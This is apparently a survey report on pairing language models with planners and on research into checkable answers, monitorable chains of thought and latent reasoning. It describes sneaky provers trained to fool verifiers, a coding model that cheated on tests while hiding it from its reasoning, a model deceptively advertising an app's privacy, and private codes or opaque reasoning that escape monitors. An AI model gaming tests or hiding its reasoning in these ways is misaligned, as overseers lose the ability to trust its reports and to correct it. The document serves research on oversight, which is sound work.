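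Writing PDDL still helps some recent models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models answering directly with the same models writing PDDL for a planner. With PDDL, GPT-5.4 solved every task in three of four sets and more than 90% of the fourth, much better than it did alone. GPT-5 mini's average score rose from 77% to 92%. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% either way, so the more legible method made little difference to its performance.

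### When the formal problem is the wrong problem

A formalisation error is a mismatch between the real task and the formal description that a planner or checker works on. Suppose someone asks a home robot to clear the table after dinner, and the model writes the goal as "nothing is on the table". A plan that puts the dishes on the floor is valid, so a sound checker will pass it. An auditor who opens the file afterwards can see what went wrong, but too late to prevent it.

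Other mistakes are easier to catch before the robot acts. A parser finds syntax errors, and a planner usually fails if the file omits an essential fact. But a file that describes a solvable task other than the one requested can pass both checks. *PDDLCoder* (2026) therefore uses different tools for syntax errors, unsolvable problems, and plans that conflict with the original request. It tests the finished plan in a separate task simulation whose rules the model has not seen.

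These silent errors were very common in early tests. *Planetarium* (2024) found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem files looked valid but only 24.8% described the right problem. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models described the right problem 24.8% to 34.2% of the time on that test. If those rates held in practice, even a perfect planner would complete no more than about a third of the tasks as intended.

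The choice of formal language greatly affects accuracy. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) studied tasks such as cooking, in which some steps can overlap. Models writing PDDL2.1, a version of PDDL that includes time, scored 99% for listing the right actions but 24% for durations, 10% for the dependencies between steps and 1% for goals. When they described the same tasks for CP-SAT, a general constraint solver, they scored above 99% on every measure. PDDL2.1 could express the tasks, but it required more definitions, which gave the models more chances to make mistakes.

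*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that training language models on examples and planner feedback mainly made their PDDL files more likely to be solvable and to produce the expected plans. According to the paper, gains in familiar domains don't necessarily carry over to new ones.

Measuring the error rate is difficult because a tester needs a correct formal version to compare with. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) could check meaning automatically in only three domains and had to rely on structural comparisons in three others. Examples in the first three domains averaged 8.2 objects, 13 starting facts and fewer than five goal conditions. A user could easily approve five conditions before an agent acts. The largest of these examples had 57 starting facts, and noticing that one was missing would be much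 harder. A real warehouse might need thousands of starting facts.

### Rules for Soar

Soar, which chooses its actions by firing rules that propose and rank them, needed people to describe each new task. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write those rules. They tested this on water-jug puzzles, such as measuring one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. One model writes a set of rules, Soar runs them, and another model reads the record of the run and suggests improvements. The system saves the best rules as examples for later attempts.

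The rules are short. For example, one pair proposes filling a jug that isn't full and then sets its contents to its full volume. Yuan and colleagues tried 100 versions of the puzzle, which on average need at least eight of Soar's decision cycles.

| Source of the rules | Puzzles solved | Average decision cycles when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Basic handwritten rules | 84% | 27,019 |
| Model with no example | 0% | None solved |
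| Model shown the handwritten rules | 55% to 66% | 20,344 to 20,670 |
| NL2GenSym | 86% to 91% | 14 to 16 |

A model that saw the handwritten rules once did worse than those rules, so the improvement came from running and revising its attempts. The very large gain in speed is partly due to a weak baseline, because the handwritten rules gave Soar little guidance about which move to prefer. Still, the revised rules were readable and close to the best possible, and nobody had to write the improvements by hand.

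This only partly relieves the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, because the system began with working rules for the same puzzle. Running the rules in Soar is also a weaker check than using VAL, because the language model writes the rules that define what each action does. A faulty rule could put exactly one litre in a jug and appear to solve the puzzle. For a physical task, someone would have to supply a trustworthy simulator or test the rules on real equipment.

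### Plans for belief-desire-intention agents

Belief-desire-intention agents choose from a library of plans according to their current beliefs. Two projects have added language models to different parts of this design.

In *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments* (Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso, 2024), people still write the agent's plans, but in near-ordinary English. One plan for getting a metal pot applies if "you are in the kitchen" and "you see the cupboard closed". A language model checks whether the agent's beliefs imply those conditions, so the belief "this room is called the kitchen" satisfies the first condition. The agent keeps its subgoals on a stack. If no plan fits, a network trained by reinforcement learning chooses the action.

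The agent attempted two tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. When the task was to find a non-living object, 30 handwritten plans raised its average score from 0.66 to 0.98 out of 1. When the task was to melt a substance, 13 plans raised the average from 0.03 to 0.67. Some of the remaining failures involved situations the plans did not cover, such as a broken stove.

The results also depended heavily on the model that matched beliefs to plans. With the same plans but a much smaller matching model, the scores fell to 0.69 and 0.23. An auditor can read each plan and judge whether a match was sensible, but cannot tell how the network produced it.

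Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, had the model write the plans as well. Each step includes a condition that the program checks afterwards, instead of relying on the model's own report of success. About 90% of these conditions require only a simple search of the agent's beliefs, usually to see whether it has recorded a value under a certain name. For the rest, the program uses a logic engine or a language model.

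The simple check can miss a large error. One question asked how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at record pace. In one trial, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's speed. It would pass a check that it had recorded a speed, but its final answer was wrong by several orders of magnitude. In another trial, the agent began with a library of plans from earlier attempts. It looked up the right quantities and got 16.95 thousand hours, but the test marked this wrong because the expected answer was 17.

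The agent used a small model with 8 billion parameters and correctly answered 9.4% of 53 questions in a single pass, or 13.2% when it had three rounds. People correctly answer about 95% of such questions. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to poor web searches and a failure to open files. They did not run the same model in an ordinary loop, so the results don't show how much the structure reduced or increased the agent's capability. Ichida and colleagues compared their agent only with a weak learned one, so their results don't show this either.

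### Search guidance written as code

In some hybrids, the language model writes a program before the agent starts work and is not used after that. The program is often a heuristic, a function that estimates how far a situation is from the goal. A planner uses it to decide which possibilities to explore first. A bad heuristic can make the search slow or unsuccessful, but it can't lead to an invalid plan, because the planner applies only legal actions and returns a plan only if it reaches the goal.

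In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models for 25 Python heuristics in each of eight domains and kept the one that did best on training tasks. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for stacking blocks is simple. For each block in the wrong place, it adds 1, plus 2 for every block on top of it.

On the three blocks of the Sussman anomaly, the starting score is 4. A adds 3 because it is misplaced with C on top of it, and B adds 1 because it is misplaced. Moving C to the table lowers the score to 2, more than any other move does. Putting A on B next would raise it to 3, because B would be misplaced with a block on top. Putting B on C instead lowers it to 1, and then putting A on B lowers it to 0. A program that always takes the best-scoring move therefore finds the three-move plan that STRIPS failed to find, and a reader can see why from one line of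 arithmetic.

The larger test had 720 tasks, many of them far bigger than those used in training.

| Heuristic | Planner software | Tasks solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| FF, a standard handmade heuristic | Python | 243 |
| Best handmade heuristic | C++ | 324 |
| Heuristic from statistical learning | C++ | 371 |
| Heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1 | Python | 373 |

The model-written heuristics won despite running in much slower software. They also matched the statistical method, whose learned weights are harder to interpret than a short program, so using readable code did not measurably reduce performance. They were weaker in some domains, such as floor-tile, where they solved 4 tasks and the best handmade heuristic solved 14. Calls to the model cost about $7 for the whole study.

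Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, reduced trial and error. They looked for heuristics that would let an agent reach the goal without searching, by always taking an improving move. If a checker found a position where no available move improved the score, it returned that position to the model as a counterexample. The model needed 3.4 attempts per domain on average instead of 25, and testing took 10.75 minutes instead of 206 hours of processor time. The heuristics also worked on nearly all of the much larger test tasks.

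Other groups have extended the method. Gestrin and Seipp (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, used models to revise C++ heuristics repeatedly until they worked across domains. The best one solved more tasks in eight new domains than any of the handmade heuristics it was compared with, and each run cost $16 to $33 in model calls. *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (2026) deals with finding the shortest plans, for which the heuristic must never overestimate the remaining distance. Its model-written programs choose which parts of a problem to simplify, and the way the heuristic is calculated from those choices guarantees that it never overestimates. The programs matched or beat the best systematic alternative in five of seven domains.

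A language model can also write a whole policy, a program that picks each action directly. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tests both policies and heuristics, which are functions that guide a search. A policy can be very fast when a domain has a simple strategy, such as taking down every tower of blocks and rebuilding. Sokoban has no such strategy, and a planner with a good heuristic can keep searching where a policy would get stuck.

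### What verification costs

Checking a finished plan takes little compute, since VAL needs only a single pass through it. Generating a plan that passes takes more. In the example with a 30% success rate per attempt and a limit of ten attempts, the model makes 3.2 attempts on average. This takes about three times the compute of a single unchecked attempt but raises the success rate to 97%.

Checking a program is harder because it has to work on tasks nobody has tried. Pereira and colleagues tested each heuristic only on training tasks, and counted a task as passed if the checker found no fault within 30 seconds. That is strong evidence but not a proof, and proving a program correct in every case can take far more work than writing it. The seL4 operating-system kernel took about 4 person-years to write and about 20 to prove correct.

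This design can manage without such a proof because the planner's search limits what a mistaken heuristic can do. If a heuristic fails on a new task, the agent may have no plan, but it won't act on an invalid one. Verification can then focus on the planner and the domain file, which stay the same when the heuristic changes.

People still have to check the domain file. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a model draft it and experts correct it, once for each domain. This is much less work than Cyc's staff faced, but the experts must notice what the model left out. McDermott's experts at DEC found omissions hard to see until a program made a mistake.

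### Work without a clear test of success

Classical planners assume that the agent knows the current situation and that each action has predictable effects. Both assumptions fail in a negotiation with a supplier. Checkers, or critics, can be more flexible than planners. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied them to travel plans, with up to ten rounds of criticism. Some critics enforced firm limits such as the budget, and others checked common-sense requirements, such as a variety of attractions. Earlier methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had satisfied all the requirements in 0.7% of cases at best, and the critics raised that rate about sixfold.

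A program can calculate the cost of a trip exactly, but it can only estimate whether the traveller will enjoy it. Kambhampati and colleagues let language models judge style and preference, without any guarantee that the judgments are right. There may be no formal test at all for an essay. Requiring a formal plan for all of an agent's work would therefore exclude much of what people use language models for.

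An agent could instead use formal plans only for actions that need them. It might write to a supplier in ordinary language but have to submit a checkable plan before paying an invoice. The checker could confirm that the amount was within budget and that a manager had approved it. It could not detect whether the agent had misled the manager in an email, so the audit would still have to cover work done without a formal plan.

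| Design | What an auditor can verify | What stays hidden | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes a problem for a planner | The stated goal and facts, and that the plan follows from them | Why the model interpreted the request that way | A domain file for each subject, model calls for each request, and planner search |
| Model proposes plans to a checker | That each step is allowed and the stated goal is met | Why the model preferred this valid plan to others | A domain file or set of critics, and repeated model calls |
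| Model writes Soar rules | What each rule does and which rules fired | Why the model wrote a rule, and how it will behave on untested tasks | Example rules, repeated test runs, and a reliable simulator for real tasks |
| People write an agent's plans and a model matches them | The plan, and whether each match looks sensible | How the model decided on the match | Handwritten plans for every situation |
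| Model writes an agent's plans | The steps, and whether each produced a recorded result | Whether the result is right, if the check only looks for its presence | Several model calls for each question |
| Model writes a search heuristic | The whole program, and the validity of every plan | Why the model designed it that way, and how well it will work on new tasks | From under $1 a domain to $33 a run in model calls, plus testing and a domain file |

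## The measured price of checkable answers and readable reasoning, 2024 to 2026

A plan checker can verify a delivery route, but most of the work people give to language models has no formal description to check it against, so an auditor has to rely on the text the model writes. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to write text that is easier to check or monitor. In the first measurement, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Later methods lose almost no accuracy, but they usually take more computation, and text that is easier to read isn't always a better record of what the model did.

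The experiments have two goals. One is an answer that a weaker checker can verify. The other is a chain of thought that a monitor, usually a second language model, can use to determine what the first model is doing and why.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting the right answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the final number was right. Contractors with 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

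The remedy was a prover-verifier game. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The game aims for two properties:

- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those that a model like the prover writes in order to fool it.

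Neural networks can't achieve either perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues tried to get close over several rounds of training. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. They train the prover in two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
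3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so that a trick that worked once should stop working.

One problem states that Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then multiplied 15 by 5 to get 75. The second mistake is harder to spot because all the arithmetic is right.

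Training became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller, and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself.

### The accuracy lost in the game

In the main human test, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments. By the last round, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as reliably as the starting model's, and the prover was much more accurate. Training against a small verifier had therefore helped human readers too, which the researchers had not assumed it would.

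But the prover kept only half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the prover and about 80% with training for correctness alone. This legibility tax of 20 points doubles the number of wrong answers, from about 20 in a hundred to 40. A user who acts only on answers that the checker accepts might still prefer the legible model, but a user who needs an answer to every question would not.

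The result comes from one set of fairly easy problems and from models with little training in conversation or reasoning. The strongest models of 2026 solve such problems easily, so the 20-point figure doesn't apply to them. The method also needs training problems with known answers and subjects in which people can justify an answer in words. Kirchner and colleagues give face recognition as a counterexample. Most people can recognise a friend but can't explain how in a way someone else could check.

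They also suspected that their design exaggerated the tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince a much weaker reader. They suggested having one model solve the problem in whatever way worked best and a second turn its working into a clear solution.

### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built this design. They first trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions for a small verifier. In its main role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. It also had a sneaky role, in which it saw the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator were based on Llama-2-7b-chat, an openly available model from 2023, and the verifier on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

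| System | Accuracy on 1,024 maths problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy fell to a tenth of a point. This is not very surprising, because the translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee still needed to test whether the translations are easier to check, but they ran no human test. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

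Comparison with the ordinary game's 22.3% probably overstates the benefit of separating the two jobs. That figure comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the game, which used much weaker models than OpenAI's and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They also note that the prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which may have lowered its score.

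The translator needs extra computing that the accuracy figures don't reflect. If it is as large as the solver and writes about as much, each answer takes roughly twice the computing. For some uses, a developer could reduce this by translating only the answers that someone wants to check.

### Whether a translated solution is a faithful record

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than the usual meaning, which requires the text to state the considerations that produced the answer. Their instructions tell the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward checks only the answer.

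In one of their samples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver multiplied 42 by 3 to get 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds of training, the main translator gave the 42 and the 126 and then wrote "Answer: 168", leaving out the addition. The sneaky translator gave the same two numbers and answered 126. The correct solution omits the step that the false one gets wrong, so the reader has to do the addition to tell which is right.

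A translation also fails the editing test for legibility. The solver reaches its answer before the translator starts, so editing the translation can't change what the solver did. The same is true of the paragraph of reasons attached to a warehouse order.

This matters less for a maths proof than for an agent's choices. Suppose a purchasing agent picks a supplier because of an instruction in an email, and a translator then writes an accurate case for that supplier based on price and delivery time. A checker could confirm every sentence without the auditor learning about the email. A developer can reduce the risk by storing the agent's original working alongside the translation, but the auditor then has to read the text that the translation was meant to replace.

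### How researchers score monitorability

Monitoring starts from the model's own chain of thought, so it avoids the gap between a solution and its translation. Researchers then need a score for how much the chain gives away. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common one, which OpenAI researchers introduced:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

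A monitor that catches 90% and clears 90% scores 0.81. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

The first factor is hard to measure when the test involves a hint. Suppose a model answers B in 20% of runs without a hint and 50% with one. In 1,000 runs with the hint, 500 end in B, but about 200 might have done so anyway, so the hint must have caused at least 300. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 240 of the 500 runs, the usual method counts these as 240 of those 300, a detection rate of 80%.

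Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, point out that this is the best case. The monitor might instead have flagged all 200 of the runs that would have ended in B anyway, and only 40 of the 300 that the hint caused, or 13%. In general, if T is the share of B answers that the monitor flags and R is the smallest share that the hint must have caused (here 0.48 and 0.6), the true detection rate lies between

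(T + R − 1) / R and T / R

with both limits kept between 0 and 1. OpenAI researchers independently published equivalent limits in October 2026. A reported gain in monitorability is more convincing if the lower limit rises as well as the upper one.

### Smaller models that think for longer

OpenAI used its score to compare models of different sizes. It trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave each the same reinforcement learning, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model that reasoned longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor.

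A likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per word, so it can do more of its reasoning internally. A smaller model has to write down more of the intermediate steps and read them back, which gives the monitor more text to examine. The relationship may not hold everywhere, because a very small model may use its chain of thought less effectively. OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model clearly did not fit the pattern of the others.

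The monitorability tax is the additional computing needed to run the smaller model for longer. OpenAI marks example multipliers on a chart but gives no overall factor in its account of the work. The computing needed to run an ordinary language model is roughly proportional to its size times the amount of text it writes, so a model a quarter of the size that writes eight times as much uses about twice the computing. At the rate of price decline that Roodman and Bye found, waiting about three months would offset that doubling.

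OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer who has decided to use more computing could usually get slightly better results by having the larger model reason for longer. Using the smaller model gives up that small difference in exchange for much easier monitoring. Users may also wait longer for an answer, because a long chain of thought can take more time to write even if the total computing is modest. OpenAI's comparison does not include waiting time.

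OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. The chains of thought the models produced in response improved monitoring, especially when the original reasoning was short. The models' direct replies helped less. Developers could defer some of this extra work by asking such questions only in suspicious cases, although even a good explanation may come too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

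### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

A simpler form of readability is writing in one language throughout. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without written examples of reasoning, mixed languages in its chains of thought. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain that were in the target language. If the target was English and 180 words of a 200-word chain were in English, the reward would be 0.9.

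DeepSeek tested the reward separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model steadily mixed languages more during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, accuracy on mathematics was about the same, and accuracy on coding fell slightly. DeepSeek judged the small loss acceptable because people preferred the more readable text.

The reward applies only to the choice of language, and R1 still usually left a decisive hint out of its reasoning when researchers tested it. But consistent language has some value to an auditor, since other models have produced unreadable reasoning. A review of how developers train openly available models, *open weight training practices and implications for cot*, notes that GPT-5 has produced "illegible gibberish" in its chain of thought, though it finds that models mostly reason understandably so far.

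### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning of stronger ones

A chain of thought might look readable and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested for this using 84,396 chains from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate science and law-school logic questions. For each correct chain, they showed a much weaker model longer and longer parts, up to the whole chain, and recorded whether it could finish the problem at each point. They averaged these results, so a chain scores well if it starts to help early.

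The most accurate models did not generally write the most useful chains. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first of the 12 models for accuracy but 11th for usefulness. Across all 12, accuracy and usefulness had a fairly weak negative correlation of −0.39.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked a small model, Phi-3-Mini, to identify wrong maths solutions. The last two columns give its score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of wrong solutions it caught with the share of solutions it flagged that were in fact wrong.

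| Model that wrote the reasoning | Its accuracy | Rank for usefulness | Checking inserted errors | Checking the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 70% | 1st | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The last column exaggerates the difference between models, because a more accurate model fails mainly on harder problems, whose errors are harder to find. When the researchers controlled for this by inserting similar errors into every model's solutions, the difference became much smaller. Clearer steps can't give a checker facts it lacks, and on the science questions, usefulness did not predict how well the small model could check solutions once the researchers controlled for length.

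Roytburg and colleagues compared existing models and did not train any to be more legible, so these results don't measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is made more legible. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the most accurate models and also among the most useful to weaker ones, so a model can have both qualities. But their chains were long, and usefulness rose with length. The models with short chains ranked from the middle to the bottom. This fits OpenAI's finding that readable reasoning adds text more than it lowers accuracy.

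### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to make existing models easier to monitor without deciding in advance what a monitor should look for. The method rewards chains of thought that are informative about the output that follows.

For each question, the model produces several chains and outputs. The training program then calculates how likely each output is after its own chain, and how likely it is on average after all the chains for that question:

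reward = (1 / length of output) × log(likelihood after its own chain / average likelihood after all chains)

Suppose a one-word answer has a likelihood of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of three other chains. The average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the answer is equally likely after all four chains, the reward is 0, because reading the chain doesn't help predict the answer. The method concentrates on the least informative chains, so the model gains nothing by improving chains that are already clear.

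A model could also earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as opening its chain with a different greeting for each answer. An earlier paper by members of the same group, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, showed that shared information between the chain and the output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient. The new method therefore also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. For example, if "the tests are too hard, so I'll fake the result" used to lead to faked results, it should still do so. The penalty discourages new codes but doesn't rule them out.

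Anwar and colleagues applied the method to GPT-OSS-120B with either a tighter or a looser limit on such changes. They also applied it to a version they first trained to reason more briefly, as a developer might do to save money.

| Version of GPT-OSS-120B | Graduate science | General knowledge and reasoning | Competition maths | Average sentences per science question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 71 |
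| Original, then the method (tighter limit) | 50.8% | 78.6% | 78.3% | 81 |
| Original, then the method (looser limit) | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% | 115 |
| Shortened | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% | 24 |
| Shortened, then the method (looser limit) | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% | 35 |

The method did not measurably reduce accuracy. The apparent three-point gain in competition maths could be chance, since that test has only 60 problems. But the original model wrote 14% to 62% more sentences on the science questions after training, and its running cost would rise by roughly the same proportion. At Roodman and Bye's rate of price decline, that increase is equivalent to a delay of about two and a half weeks to a little over two months.

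The benefit of the longer chains to the original model is less clear. On the science questions, the share of chains containing at least one passage that measurably changed the likelihood of the final answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, which is within the margin of error. The benefit was larger for the model whose reasoning had been shortened. Using Emmons and colleagues' ratings of legibility and coverage, Anwar and colleagues found that the method recovered 56% of the monitorability lost on the science questions while preserving 80% of the savings in text. The shortening had also made the model less accurate, so a developer who cuts reasoning too far can lose both capability and legibility.

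The method worked best on models that had learned to hide something. In one test, a small coding model had learned to pass the visible tests without solving the problem and to keep this out of its chain of thought. The method had these effects:

- Such cheating fell from 86% of attempts to 27%.
- Correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%.
- The monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating, up from 1%, with false alarms on about 4% of other attempts.

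This is a negative capability tax, but only compared with a model the researchers had deliberately spoiled. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

### Training models to state what influenced them

Fu and colleagues took a more direct approach. They wrote pairs of tasks that were identical except that one version added something to influence the model, such as a suggested answer, new evidence or a reason to deceive. They then trained three models, with 4 to 24 billion parameters, to describe the role of the addition in their chains of thought. Two of their training methods had the model learn from a copy of itself that had extra instructions to be explicit. The third was reinforcement learning with this reward:

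| | Chain says the influence decided the answer | Chain doesn't say so |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't follow it | −2 | 0 |

The tests covered every combination of three models, three methods and three monitors. The usual monitorability score, based on the upper limit for detection, rose in all 27 combinations, and the version based on the lower limit rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30 points out of 100.

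In one example, an app claimed to protect privacy but collected its users' data, and the prompt included a warning that the product manager's promotion depended on downloads. The original model wrote in its chain of thought that it must refuse to deceive people, but still advertised the app's privacy. After training, the model also advertised privacy, but wrote in its chain of thought that it was doing so to get downloads. Monitors that had almost always missed the warning's influence now reported it every time. Customers would be no better off, but an auditor would have an accurate account of why the app misled them.

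The reward has a serious weakness as a safety measure because it gives 4 points to a model that openly follows an instruction to deceive and none to one that ignores the instruction. In the tasks that ask for a deliberately wrong answer, giving that answer and admitting it scores higher than answering correctly. The reward does nothing to protect accuracy, so the gains in monitorability don't establish that the method preserves capability. A developer would need to add a reward for correct and honest answers and then measure the capability loss again.

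### The prices compared

The table uses the four measures of cost from the start of the report. It omits gains in readability because the methods aim at different kinds of readability.

| Method | Accuracy | Computing to run | Labour and data | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | About 60% instead of 80% | No second model needed to write the answer | Problems with known answers | Tested on grade-school maths |
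| Solver and translator | 56.9% instead of 57.0% | Roughly double, if the translator is as large and writes as much | Problems with known answers | Tested on grade-school maths |
| Smaller model thinking longer | Comparable | Higher, by an amount that depends on size and length | No special labels | Tested on maths, science and coding |
| One-language reward | About equal in maths, slightly lower in coding | No figure for any change in length | A program that counts words | Any written reasoning |
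| Reward for informative reasoning | From 0.8 points lower to 2.9 higher | About 14% to 62% more text | No labels or monitor | Any task with a chain and an output |
| Reward for stating influences | Not protected by the reward | No figure for any change in length | Paired tasks and an AI judge | Influences that resemble the training tasks |

Only the first method has a large measured loss of accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues did not measure how fast accuracy rises with computing, so their results don't show how much extra computing would make up the 20 points. For the later methods, the known increases in computing are mostly a factor of two or less. Weight-sparse transformers, which make the network itself easier to read, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

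These methods also require little labour compared with writing rules by hand. Training data with known answers already exists for mathematics and much of programming, and Anwar and colleagues' method doesn't need such data. The prover-verifier game would take more labour in subjects without clear answers, because someone would have to judge each solution before the verifier could learn from it.

In these comparisons, the model without the special training still writes out a chain of thought in words, so they measure only the capability lost by making that text clearer. A developer could instead build a model that does more of its reasoning without writing anything, for example through recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times for each word. If such models turn out to be much more capable for the same amount of computing, choosing readable reasoning will also mean giving up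 that extra capability.

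## What models gain by reasoning without writing it down, 2025 to December 2026

Language models write out their reasoning partly because a network can do only so many calculations in sequence before it produces its next word. On a long problem, it has to put intermediate results into text and read them back. Recurrent depth loosens that limit, and so, less obviously, does training a better ordinary model. Both can make a model more capable while leaving less of its reasoning in the text, so a developer who insists on readable reasoning may have to give up some of the gains. The published gains from recurrent depth are modest so far, but better training would be much harder to give up.

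### Why text is a narrow channel

A transformer passes each token (roughly a word) up through a stack of layers. Each layer can also use what the same layer computed for earlier tokens, but information never moves back down the stack. A result from the top layer can reach the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

A token can convey far less information than a model's internal state can hold. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 conveys at most log2(200,000), or about 17.6 bits. An internal state of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits, about 9,000 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the loss, because a network doesn't use all that capacity and can still access parts of the state when it generates later tokens. But a model that leans 60% towards one approach and 40% towards another has to write down one of them or use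 a sentence to describe both.

Latent reasoning is reasoning that stays in a model's internal state. Researchers use "neuralese" for reasoning in a form people can't reliably understand (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Plain English isn't a particularly efficient medium for an AI system, so competing companies have a reason to move away from it.

### Counting the steps behind each word

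A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, sends each word through some of its layers more than once. *Improving one small model* describes a simple case from a contest that limited the finished model to 16 million bytes. The network runs most of its layers once but repeats layers 3, 4 and 5, which takes no extra space, unlike adding new layers.

The table compares hypothetical models on a calculation with 1,024 steps that must happen in order. It assumes that each layer does one step and that each written word can carry everything the model needs to continue the calculation.

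| Model | Layers stored | Steps per word | Words needed for 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, run once | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 64 layers, run once | 64 | 64 | 16 |
| 32 layers, run twice | 32 | 64 | 16 |
| 32 layers, run 32 times | 32 | 1,024 | 1 |

A monitor has the same amount of text to read whether a model has 64 layers or runs 32 layers twice, so looping isn't harmful in itself. The concern is that looping makes it easier to add steps. Making an ordinary network 32 times deeper means storing and training 32 times as many layers, but a developer may be able to increase the number of passes in a looped network after most of the training is finished.

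Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind named this quantity "opaque serial depth" in 2026. It is the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through readable text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a measure that companies could report, and Redwood has proposed that they do so regularly, with outside verification.

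The number of passes a model makes on each word may not always limit how long its hidden calculation can get. Huginn, an experimental looped model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has a memory-saving mode in which early passes on one word can read what later passes stored for previous words. That may let information move from later passes to earlier ones without going through text, in which case the hidden calculation could keep growing from word to word.

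### What looping gains at equal size and at equal computing

A forum post from September 2026, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, quotes one estimate of the benefit. Running the repeated block twice made a model perform as if it had about 1.38 times as many parameters. Applied to a model with 10 trillion parameters, and assuming that nearly all of the network is inside the repeated block, the estimate gives these comparisons:

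| Model | Parameters stored | Relative computing per word | Performs like an ordinary model with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, two passes | 10 trillion | 20 | 13.8 trillion |
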